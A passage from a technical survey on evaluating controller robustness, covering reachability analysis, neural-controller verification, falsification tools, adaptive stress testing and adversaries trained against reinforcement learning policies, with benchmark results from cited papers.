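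Even a fine grid gives only an approximation. On the four-state games, one program's tube was about 7% smaller than an established solver's. The two programs smooth the solution differently and use different assumptions about what lies beyond the grid. When these choices were matched, the results agreed to within 0.6%. Such differences matter because a tube that is too small counts some unsafe states as safe.

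Ordinary grid solvers don't bound this error. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) does, for the task of reaching a target without failing on the way. Its program keeps a lower and an upper bound on V for each cell. It simulates one step from the centre of the cell and draws a box around the result, large enough to hold every state the cell could lead to. The lowest and highest values in the box give the cell's lower and upper bounds. The controller can succeed from anywhere in the cell if the lower bound is positive, and from nowhere in it if the upper bound is zero or negative. The program splits the undecided cells and repeats the process.

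On three systems with two, three and four states, this method settled between 88.0% and 97.7% of the state space in 5 to 32 minutes on a laptop. With five states, the program ran out of its 18 GB of memory after settling 11.5%. The guarantee is stronger than an ordinary solver's, but it covers a narrower problem, because the model moves in discrete time steps and has no disturbance. If the model included disturbances, the box would have to contain the effect of every allowed one, which would make it larger and leave more cells undecided.

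A neural network can replace the grid, because it can represent a function of 40 variables with a modest number of weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) train such networks in *Contract2Reach* and compare them with three earlier methods on a quadrotor with 13 states and an artificial system with 40. They drew a million random starting states and simulated the controller that each network implies. The false-safe rate is the share of supposedly safe starts that ended in failure. For the artificial system, whose true boundary between safe and unsafe states is known, they also compared 100 two-dimensional slices of that boundary. These are the results at each method's best learning rate:

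| Method | False-safe, 13 states | False-safe, 40 states | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves, 40 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

MPC-DeepReach had the lowest false-safe rates but the most slices with a wrong boundary, including 9% where it produced no boundary. These slices take up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so random starting states almost never fall in them, but an adversary could search for them.

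Lee and colleagues prove that their method converges to the true value as its steps shrink, but only if every step is exact. A trained network is approximate, and it still labels some unsafe states as safe. Their model also has no disturbance, so its 40 states aren't directly comparable with the four in Weekly and Bayen's pursuit games.

Learned value functions can account for wind, which in a city changes from street to street. Assuming the strongest gust everywhere would keep a drone on the ground, but assuming that the present wind will last could lead to a crash. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) train value functions for a disturbance whose limit grows over time. In flight, the drone uses estimates of the current wind and how fast it is worsening, and assumes that it will keep worsening at that rate. The method worked better than earlier ones on a quadcopter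 in simulation and in real flights, but any guarantee depends on how accurately the network has learned the values.

Random sampling is another way to avoid storing a grid. *HJ-Gauss*, by Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), replaces the game's equation with a series of heat equations. The solution of a heat equation at a point can be estimated by averaging over random samples drawn around it, so memory grows only in proportion to the number of samples times the number of state variables. A million samples with 45 state variables take 360 MB at 8 bytes per number.

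Molu and colleagues applied the method to a 45-state game between rockets, the most states of any game against an adversary described here. But the series converges to the solution of a simplified equation, which in general isn't the solution of the original game. On small games, the relative error against a grid solution was between 0.03 and 0.20. For the 45-state game, they report that the change between rounds fell almost to zero, which shows that the calculation converged but not that its answer was correct. Their largest demonstration, a flock of 100,000 starlings, uses a separate value function for each smaller flock, so it isn't one game with 100,000 players.

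### Neural controllers in a closed loop

When the controller is a neural network, the evaluator needs to know which commands the network could give in each state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies controllers with inaccurate estimates of their own position. An adversary chooses the error, within fixed limits.

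Their simpler case is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a short formula turns the estimate into a steering command. The worst error for that formula is easy to find, so they could solve the game without bounding a network. This took two seconds or less on a grid with 101 points for each of three state variables. The aircraft stays on the runway for the 20 seconds tested if the estimation errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors seen in simulated test images.

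The second case is a rover controlled by a neural network. Lin and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the steering command at each point of a grid with 100 values for each of three states and for time. Bounding the command at all 100 million points took about 30 minutes on one GPU, while solving the game took about 20 seconds. The adversary in the game can choose any command within the bounds, including some the network would never give, so the computed unsafe region is too large.

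They also tested random sampling on the planning algorithm that the network had learned to imitate. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state and missed many of the unsafe states they had identified by solving the game. The estimates had stabilized after a tenth of the runs, so an evaluator who checked only for convergence would have trusted them. Random errors tend to cancel out over a run, whereas an adversary can keep pushing in the same direction.

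Most verifiers for neural controllers start with a set of possible states rather than a grid. They bound the commands that the network could give anywhere in that set, work out where those commands could lead, and enclose the result in a simple shape. They repeat this for each time step. Storing a box takes only two numbers per state variable, so this approach can handle more state variables than a grid can. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest annual competition for these tools.

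But the error grows with every step. Lin and colleagues compared their grid method with NNV, a widely used tool of this kind, on a rover with one obstacle. The table shows the volume of states that each method couldn't prove safe:

| Time horizon | Grid method | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
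| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 seconds on a GPU. The grid solution is itself approximate, and the network bounds make it somewhat too large, so the ratios compare two estimates.

The growth comes from the wrapping effect. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size, the smallest upright box around it after the first step has twice its area. The verifier then turns that box, and the next box is twice as large again. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box has 256 times its area. A neural controller can make this worse, because the bounds on its commands are looser over a larger set, and looser bounds enlarge the next set further.

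Starting with smaller sets reduces the error. For this comparison, NNV divided the starting set into 100 slices by the rover's heading. Also dividing each of the two position coordinates into 100 intervals would give a million pieces, as many as the grid has points.

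## Searching for damaging disturbances in simulation

Accounting for every state a controller could reach takes too much computation once the system has more than a few state variables. A simulation search follows one run at a time, so it can handle far larger systems. The evaluator simulates the controller, changes the disturbance to make the outcome worse, and repeats. Like any attack, the search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

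### A disturbance planned 40 steps ahead

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, searched for damaging disturbances to eight controllers. They simulated five systems: two with randomly generated equations, a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a small power grid. At every instant the disturbance w had to satisfy

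‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖₂,

where x is the state, u is the controller's command, and C and D are fixed matrices. The target state is x = 0, so a controller that lets the system drift away from it usually gives the adversary more force to use.

A neural network, optimized separately for each controller, produced the disturbance. Every 10 steps of a 200-step run, gradient descent adjusted this network to maximize the loss over the next 40 steps. The simulation then advanced 10 steps, and the adversary planned again. These are the average losses over 50 runs:

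| Controller | Random system 1 | Random system 2 | Cart and pole | Quadrotor | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| MBP | unstable | unstable | unstable | 545.7 | unstable |
| PPO | unstable | unstable | 172.1 | 137.6 | unstable |
| RARL | unstable | unstable | 41.2 | 63.1 | 2.17 |
| Robust LQR | 1,009 | 1,900 | 42.2 | 64.8 | 0.99 |
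| Robust MPC | 873 | 1,667 | 47.8 | unstable | 0.92 |
| Robust MBP | 1,111 | 1,855 | 50.0 | 25.7 | 7.68 |
| Robust PPO | 2,321 | 1,669 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 8.91 |

LQR is a standard linear controller. MBP and PPO are neural networks, MBP trained with knowledge of the system's equations and PPO without it. RARL is a neural network trained against an adversary. The four "robust" controllers are proven stable under every allowed disturbance, and Donti and colleagues attribute the one failure among them to numerical problems in the software.

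MBP had the lowest loss on all five systems under ordinary conditions, but the adversary destabilized it on four of them. Those failures are conclusive, but PPO and RARL have no stability proof, so a stronger search might still destabilize them on the systems where they stayed stable. All the finite losses in the table are lower bounds, so a small difference such as 41.2 against 42.2 doesn't establish which controller is more robust.

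The threat model also affects the results. On another random system, the disturbance's total energy was limited, as it is for the H∞ norm. No controller became unstable, and the adversary raised the losses by only 21% to 27%.

### What the search costs

The experiments on the quadrotor and the first random system took about a day on a laptop. Those on the cart and pole and the second random system took about three days. Donti and colleagues report that computing the adversarial disturbances took most of this time. They tested the neural controllers repeatedly during training and again at the end, so the totals cover many evaluations.

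The paper's two run-time tables cover the controllers but not the adversary. One gives the time to run each controller for 50 test episodes in parallel, which ranged from about half a second to 56 minutes. The other gives the time to train each neural controller, which ranged from 23 minutes to 19 hours.

A worked example shows why the adversary takes so much computation. In a 200-step episode, planning every 10 steps means 20 plans. Suppose that each plan takes 50 gradient steps, and that each gradient step simulates the next 40 steps. The adversary then simulates

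20 × 50 × 40 = 40,000 steps,

which is 200 times as many as the episode itself. Backward passes triple the computation, so the total is about 600 times the cost of a plain rollout. A test over 50 episodes would take as much computation as 30,000 plain rollouts.

The length of the episode cancels out, which leaves a general formula:

overhead ≈ 3 × gradient steps × horizon / re-planning interval.

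Doubling the horizon, the number of gradient steps or the planning frequency doubles the overhead. More gradient steps bring each plan closer to a peak in the loss, though it may be only a local one. A longer horizon lets the adversary accept a smaller effect now to cause more damage later, but gradients become less reliable over long simulations. Frequent planning matters because the last steps of each plan are chosen without considering damage beyond the horizon. With a 40-step horizon and a new plan every 10 steps, the adversary discards the last 30 steps of each plan and recomputes them while looking further ahead.

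Optimizing all 200 steps at once would have an overhead of only 150 with the same number of gradient steps, but this much larger problem might need many more gradient steps.

### Guaranteed performance against a black-box controller

This attack needs gradients through the controller. If they are unavailable, an evaluator can estimate them by changing each disturbance value in turn, which takes 81 simulations per gradient for a 40-step plan with two values per step. This raises the overhead in the worked example from 600 to 16,200.

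Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, avoid repeated simulations by learning during a single run. The evaluator knows the equations of the controlled system and sees each command, but the controller can be any program, including one that adapts. Computing the best disturbance is infeasible in general under these conditions, so they set a weaker goal. They fix a class of simple disturbance rules and measure the generator's regret:

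regret = cost under the best rule in the class − cost that the generator caused.

The best rule is the one that would have caused the most cost in hindsight. Each rule computes the disturbance from the controller's last H commands:

w_t = M₁u_{t−1} + M₂u_{t−2} + … + M_H u_{t−H}.

The entries of the matrices M form one long vector m, whose length may not exceed a limit D. In a linear system with a quadratic cost, the cost that a rule causes is approximately a quadratic function of m. Choosing the best rule is therefore a trust-region problem:

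maximize mᵀPm + pᵀm, subject to ‖m‖ ≤ D.

Gradient ascent can fail even on a one-variable version of this problem. For m between −1 and 1, m² + m has its maximum of 2 at m = 1, but a search that starts below −½ climbs to m = −1, where the value is 0. Trust-region solvers can find the maximum to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, even with many variables, because the problem has a single limit on overall length. The quadratic programs that Braatz and colleagues used in their hardness proof limit each variable separately and are NP-hard.

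At each time step, the generator does the following:

1. It applies the disturbance given by the current rule and observes the command and the cost.
2. It works out how the latest cost would have depended on m, by simulating only the most recent steps. Earlier disturbances hardly matter because their effects fade in a stable system.
3. It adds this quadratic function to the sum of the earlier ones, along with a random linear term that discourages sudden jumps between rules.
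4. It solves the trust-region problem for the total to get the next rule.

Ghai and colleagues prove that the expected regret over T steps is at most a constant times √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so it is about one tenth as large for a run 100 times longer. But the constant can be enormous, because for this type of problem it includes the factor d^(5/2) × H^(3/2), where d is the number of entries in m and H is the memory length in steps. With d = 80 and H = 10, that factor is about 1.8 million, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful for a run of a few hundred steps.

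Low regret is also not a certificate of robustness, because a disturbance outside the class might do far more damage. The comparison keeps the controller's recorded commands fixed, although a real controller would have reacted differently to a different disturbance.

The experiments give better evidence of the method's strength. Ghai and colleagues tested it on 11 random linear systems with four states, using ten starting points for each system and runs of 200 steps. They scaled the cost so that the strongest generator against each controller scored 1:

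| Disturbance generator | LQR | Adaptive controller | H∞ controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region method | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| H∞ disturbance | 0.980 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| Sine wave | 0.564 | 0.540 | 0.767 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.444 | 0.438 | 0.744 |
| Random directions | 0.328 | 0.323 | 0.552 |

Random disturbances did much less damage than deliberate ones. The H∞ disturbance is the theoretical optimum against the H∞ controller, so the new method could only match it there. The new method outperformed the H∞ disturbance most against the adaptive controller, but only by about 5%. The 1,980 runs took about 15 minutes in total, or less than half a second each.

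They also generated wind for a quadrotor with 13 state variables in AirSim, a drone simulator. The quadrotor's equations are nonlinear, so the generator used a linear approximation around hovering flight, and the regret theorem doesn't cover this case. The generator could change the wind every 0.25 seconds, which kept the gusts to realistic frequencies. Against AirSim's built-in controller, the trust-region method and the H∞ disturbance were about equally effective. Against PX4, a widely used autopilot, the H∞ wind lost much of its effect because PX4 adapted to it, while the trust-region method also adapted and remained effective. The simulation ran in approximately real time.

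### A game whose worst case is known

Ghai and colleagues could compare their generator only with other generators, which leaves open how far all of them fell short of the true worst case. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solves a much simpler problem exactly. The system has one state, starts at zero and follows

x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t.

The disturbance w is between −1 and 1, and a is an unknown constant between −Δ and Δ. The loss is the largest magnitude that x reaches. Ho proves that the best possible controller has a worst-case loss of exactly 1 + Δ. This controller tracks the range of values of a that fit the data so far and acts as if a were its midpoint.

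The worst attack takes two steps. For Δ = 5, the disturbance first pushes the state from 0 to 1. The new state gives no information about a, which has only multiplied a state of zero, so the controller still uses an estimate of 0 for a and does nothing. If a is actually 5 and the next disturbance is 1, the state jumps to 6. The controller can then determine a exactly, and it keeps the state between −1 and 1 from then on.

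An evaluator can use this problem to check an attack program. A loss above 1 + Δ against the best controller would indicate an error in the program or the proof. If the loss is lower, the gap measures how much the attack missed. Ho ran several kinds of search, including random restarts, for values of Δ from 0.25 to 500. No search found a loss above 1 + Δ, and the two-move attack reached that value to machine precision. Since the two-move attack came from the proof, its success doesn't show that a general-purpose search would have found the worst case without the proof.

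The same system shows why an adversary needs to look ahead. Suppose that a worse controller always assumes that a is at one end of its possible range. With Δ = 5, the disturbance pushes the state to 1, and the controller assumes that a is 5. If a is actually −5, the adversary can drive the state to −11 on the next move, but this reveals a. An adversary that maximizes only the next step would make this move, and the state would get no larger than 11 in magnitude. If the adversary instead drives the state only to −9, a could still be anywhere from −5 to −3. The controller assumes one end of this range, and if a is at the other end, the state reaches a magnitude of 19.

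The choice of loss also affects which controller looks better. When a is 1 and the only disturbance is an initial push of 1/6, the best controller for Δ = 5 leaves the state at 1/6 forever. A controller given the value of a would return it to zero, so the gap between their total losses grows in proportion to the run length T. Ho constructs another controller that occasionally tests the system with ever larger commands. Its excess total loss grows only with √T, but its peak has no limit. A search that maximizes total loss, as in the laptop and AirSim experiments, can therefore miss a brief but dangerous peak.

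### Turning a safety rule into a score

Engineers often state requirements as rules about time, such as "the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". Falsification is a search for an input that breaks such a rule. A plain pass or fail doesn't tell the search whether it is getting closer, so most tools compute a robustness score from the simulated run. For this rule, the score is

minimum over the first 20 seconds of (120 − speed).

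With a speed limit of 120, a peak of 112 scores 8, while a peak of 121 scores −1 and breaks the rule. Temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, extends this scoring to longer rules. "Always" and "and" take the lowest margin, while "eventually" and "or" take the highest. An optimizer can then search for inputs that push the score below zero using only simulations, without gradients.

Mixing units can mislead the search. Suppose the engine speed must also stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute, and a run leaves margins of 100 revolutions per minute and 40 units of car speed. The combined score is the smaller margin, 40, so the search focuses on the car's speed, although the engine is within about 2% of its limit. The falsification tool ForeSee avoids this by scoring one part of the rule at a time. It chooses the part with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many branches and returns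 more often to those that have given better results.

### The 2026 falsification competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools on systems including a car's automatic transmission, an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, a pacemaker and a line of five cars. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organizers also tested uniformly random inputs.

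Even with this limit, the tools can't search every possible input signal. In the more restricted format, the transmission's throttle and brake could change at most every five seconds, so about 14 numbers describe a 33-second test. The table gives the number of successful trials for three transmission requirements, with the average number of simulations in successful trials in brackets:

| Tool | Stay in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting | Speed below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | Speed below 120 for 20 s |
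|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 (1.5) | 10 (472) | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (1.7) | 4 (982) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (13) | 9 (294) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (1.3) | 10 (252) | 8 (473) |
| CRLFal | 10 (13) | 10 (53) | 10 (31) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1.7) | 9 (317) | 10 (1) |

Random inputs violated the first requirement almost immediately and did better than ARIsTEO on the second. On the third, 15,000 random simulations found no violation. CRLFal found one in every trial, although its developers limited it to 100 simulations. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation.

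GLLMPro broke the third requirement on its first simulation every time. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, and the prompt includes the signal names. Holding the throttle open without braking is an obvious way to make a car go fast, and GPT-5 may also have seen this public benchmark during training. But knowing which inputs to favour isn't always enough. ATheNA failed in all ten trials even though its developers had added a hint that favoured high throttle and low brake.

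The simulation counts leave out other work. ARIsTEO builds a fast approximation of the system and runs up to 1,500 further tests on that approximation per trial. The counts also exclude GLLMPro's calls to GPT-5 and the hours ATheNA's developers spent studying each system to write their hints. The teams used different computers. Khandait and colleagues name no winner, partly because several tools can't handle all the requirements.

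The organizers replay the submitted inputs to check that they break the rules. In one case, the checker rejected inputs with throttle values just below the forbidden value of 61.2 because the results file had rounded the throttle values up to exactly 61.2.

### What an unbroken requirement means

The pressure in a steam condenser with a neural controller must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run. No tool found a violation of this requirement, but one may still exist that the tools missed with their search methods, input formats and budgets.

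One of the rules for the line of five cars shows that a weak search can miss a fault. The rule requires the last two cars to stay at least 8 units apart for five seconds at some point in every 30-second window. Random inputs and ARIsTEO never broke it in ten trials, but CRLFal and ForeSee each did so in eight. Someone using only the first two methods would have had no more evidence of a fault than for the condenser.

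The algorithm Part-X also computes bounds on the share of inputs that break a rule, but some of these bounds were clearly wrong. For a rule about second gear, it found violations in all ten trials, and random inputs needed only 74 simulations on average to find one. Yet its 95% confidence upper bound on the share of violating inputs was zero.

### Looking for likely failures

A falsifying input may also be unrealistic. For example, the transmission tests allow full throttle and full braking together. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) formulates this search as a reinforcement learning problem and applies it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. The search treats the tested system as a black box.

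If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. The search can therefore use the natural logarithm of each step's probability as a reward and maximize the total. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution. Compared with still air, one gust of four standard deviations lowers the total by 8, while ten gusts of one standard deviation lower it by 5. If both sequences would crash a drone, the search should rank the ten mild gusts higher because they are about 20 times as likely.

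Most runs end without a failure, so the search also needs a measure of how close each one came. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies adaptive stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's path. It subtracts the miss distance from the reward when a run ends without a failure, which plays the same role as a robustness score.

The search algorithm affects how much computation a search needs and which failures it finds. In tests on self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning reached higher-probability failures than Monte Carlo tree search, and did so more efficiently. Lee also describes a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make only one of them fail. Engineers can use it to check whether an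 update has introduced a new fault. Both versions return individual failures, not the total probability of failure, which evaluators estimate by sampling.

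## Training an adversary against a reinforcement learning policy

An evaluator can train an adversary to pick a damaging perturbation in whatever state the run has reached. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each choice can take as little as one forward pass. By contrast, a simulation search usually has to start again for every run, and Donti and colleagues had to replan their gradient-based disturbances every few steps.

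### The adversary's own decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

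Suppose that the policy is fixed and an adversary can alter what it observes. In the true state s, the adversary shows the policy a false state ŝ from an allowed set, such as all states within ε of s. The policy reacts to ŝ, but its action takes effect in s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe the adversary's task as a Markov decision process of its own, which has the same states. Its actions are the false states, and

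p_adv(s′ | s, ŝ) = sum over a of π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

R_adv(s, ŝ) = −sum over a of π(a | ŝ) R(s, a).

For example, suppose a car's policy brakes when the distance reading to the car ahead is below 10 metres. The true distance is 9 metres, and the adversary may shift the reading by up to 2 metres. If the adversary changes the reading to 11 metres, the car doesn't brake. In the adversary's decision process, this change is therefore an action that moves the car closer to a crash, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the car's reward.

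The adversary may instead alter the action after the policy has chosen it, as a faulty motor would. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, write out this version. The adversary's action is now a perturbation δ, with no entry larger than ε, and

p_adv(s′ | s, δ) = sum over a of π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a + δ)

R_adv(s, δ) = −sum over a of π(a | s) R(s, a + δ).

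In both versions, the tested policy is part of the adversary's environment. A Markov decision process has an optimal policy under mild conditions, so a single rule for choosing perturbations gives the tested policy its lowest expected reward from every starting state. If the states are few enough to list, standard algorithms can compute this rule exactly in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues did so for a small grid world. The tested policy always reached its target without interference, but an adversary that could shift the observed position by one square made it run into a trap repeatedly. The policy was a table with no neural network, so the weakness lay in its decisions and not in how a network processed its input.

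The result assumes that the policy has no memory. If the policy's actions depend on earlier observations, the adversary has to take those into account, which makes its problem larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore used adversaries with memory against policies with memory.

### Hundreds of adversaries for one policy

A walking robot has too many states to list, so the evaluator trains a neural network as the adversary, using the same kind of algorithm that trained the policy. At each step the network outputs a perturbation, the program clips it to the allowed size, the policy acts, and the network receives the negative of the policy's reward. The evaluator can do this by running the policy, without access to its gradients. Training may not find the strongest adversary, so the policy's expected reward under attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case reward.

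Training one adversary can take as many simulated steps as training the policy. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained every policy and most of the adversaries for 2 million steps each. The strength of a trained adversary depends heavily on settings such as its learning rate, and the evaluator can't know the best settings in advance.

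Zhang and colleagues tried many attack settings and counted only the strongest result. They tested policies for four simulated robots with six attacks, two of which involved a search over settings. For Robust Sarsa, which uses an estimate of future rewards to choose false states, they trained 30 versions. For the other, the trained adversary, they trained 100 to 200 adversaries per policy, varying the learning rates and other settings. Training 200 adversaries for 2 million steps each takes 400 million steps, 200 times as many as training one policy for 2 million steps.

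They also had to choose which policy to test, because reinforcement learning gives very different results from one random seed to the next. For each training method, they trained 21 policies, ranked them using four of the attacks that needed less computation, and trained adversaries only against the median policy. Testing all 21 this way would have required training between 2,100 and 4,200 adversaries per method.

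The table gives average rewards for policies trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and with SA-PPO, which adds a penalty if small changes in the observation change the action. The third attack in the table picks the false state that changes the action most.

| Robot | Policy | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
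| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

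The ordinary Ant policy kept 93% of its reward under random noise, but the trained adversary made the robot walk backwards, which turned the reward negative. The random-noise test takes less computation, but it can also rank policies in the wrong order. PPO scored higher than SA-PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant under random noise, but more than 3,000 points lower on both under the trained adversary.

Robust Sarsa was nearly as effective as the trained adversary against some policies and much weaker against others. It left a HalfCheetah policy with memory with a reward of 2,899, while the trained adversary drove the reward down to −886. On Walker2d, however, Robust Sarsa reduced the corresponding policy's reward to 1,259, and the best trained adversary reduced it only to 1,523. Even training 100 to 200 adversaries can therefore fail to find a stronger attack.

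Zhang and colleagues averaged over 50 runs per test, but the results of single runs varied widely. Counting only the lowest score may therefore slightly overstate the damage, because the lowest of 200 noisy averages tends to be lower than that adversary's true average. An evaluator can correct for this by running the strongest adversary again with new random seeds.

### Attacks based on estimated values

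Some attacks, including Robust Sarsa, use a critic instead of training an adversary. The critic is a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. At every step, the attack searches for an allowed perturbation that leads the policy to choose an action with a low Q. Training a critic generally takes fewer steps than training an adversary. Andam and colleagues used between 200,000 and 1 million steps for Robust Sarsa.

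These attacks are weak because an ordinary critic's value estimates don't account for later interference. Suppose that a policy must choose between route A, which normally earns 10, and route B, which earns 6. Further along route A, a small perturbation can push the policy into a trap, which leaves it with 0. Route B has no such weak point. A value-based attack steers the policy onto route B because 6 is less than 10, whereas the best adversary would let it take route A and then push it into the trap. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that four common kinds of attack can fail in this way, including those that maximize the change in the action.

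Nie and colleagues correct the critic by building the later interference into its values. For perturbed actions, their update rule is

Q_adv(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × mean over s′ of [ min over allowed δ of the mean over a′ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ],

where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. In the example, without discounting, route A now has a value of 0 and route B still has 6, so the attack chooses route A. Nie and colleagues prove that repeating the update leads to the exact values under the best possible adversary. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.99, about 460 repetitions reduce it to a hundredth.

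The proof requires an exact minimum and an exact table of values. In practice, the critic is a neural network and a short gradient search approximates the minimum, so the critic's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The evaluator has to run the policy with the perturbations that the search finds and measure the reward.

These are the rewards for policies trained with TD3, another standard algorithm:

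| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Ordinary critic | Adversary-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 | 1,110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

The new critic reduced the reward much more than the ordinary one did on all four robots. But Nie and colleagues did not train a separate adversary against the same policies, so it is unclear how close these rewards are to the worst case.

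This method needs no adversary network, but it saves less computation for an evaluator than for a developer. A developer can train the critic alongside the policy, using the same simulated runs. For Walker2d, this raised training time from 1.60 to 3.05 hours with PPO and from 1.87 to 5.41 hours with TD3, for the same number of steps. An evaluator who receives a finished policy has to train a new critic with new runs in the environment.

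### Splitting the adversary in two

Sun and colleagues train the adversary to choose only which action to aim for, then use a gradient attack to find a false observation that pushes the policy toward that action. This is possible because the false observation affects the outcome only through the action it produces. It also leaves the adversary with less to learn. An adversary that alters observations directly has to output one number for every number in the observation, which is 111 for Ant, while the robot's action has only eight. In a video game, the observation is an image, while the action is one of at most 18 moves.

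Their method, PA-AD, has two parts, a director and an actor. For a robot, each step works like this:

1. The director, a neural network, looks at the true state and picks a target action.
2. The actor uses the policy's gradients to find an allowed false state that brings the policy's action as close as possible to the target.
3. The policy acts on the false state.
4. The director receives the reversed reward and learns from it.

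Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, together with an exact actor, is an optimal adversary. Their actor is approximate, and in most of the experiments it takes only a single gradient step. Unlike the directly trained adversary, their method also requires white-box access. If a task has more action variables than observation variables, splitting the adversary into a director and an actor may add more computation than it saves.

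The split helped most with images. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of adversary for the same number of steps against policies that play Atari games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the tested policy scored 21 without an attack, 20 against the directly trained adversary and −21 against PA-AD. In RoadRunner, the corresponding scores were 46,278, 43,615 and 0. An evaluator who used only the direct method would have concluded that these policies were robust.

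PA-AD also found large weaknesses in policies that had withstood the hundreds of adversaries in the earlier protocol. The table compares the lowest reward that Zhang and colleagues found under any attack with the reward under the strongest of 50 PA-AD adversaries. ATLA, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, alternates between training the policy and training an adversary. The version in the table also has a memory and the SA-PPO penalty.

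| Robot | SA-PPO, earlier lowest | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA, earlier lowest | ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 |

A policy's worst-case reward depends only on which perturbations the threat model allows, so the earlier figures were too high by at least these differences, apart from sampling noise. But PA-AD isn't always stronger. It reduced the ordinary HalfCheetah policy's reward to −356, while the directly trained adversary reduced it to −660.

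On Walker2d and Ant, a PA-AD adversary took about a quarter less time to train than a directly trained one. PA-AD saves more time by needing fewer attempts. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each method on Walker2d. Only one of the directly trained adversaries reduced the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the reward without an attack. With PA-AD, about a tenth of the settings reduced the reward to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000.

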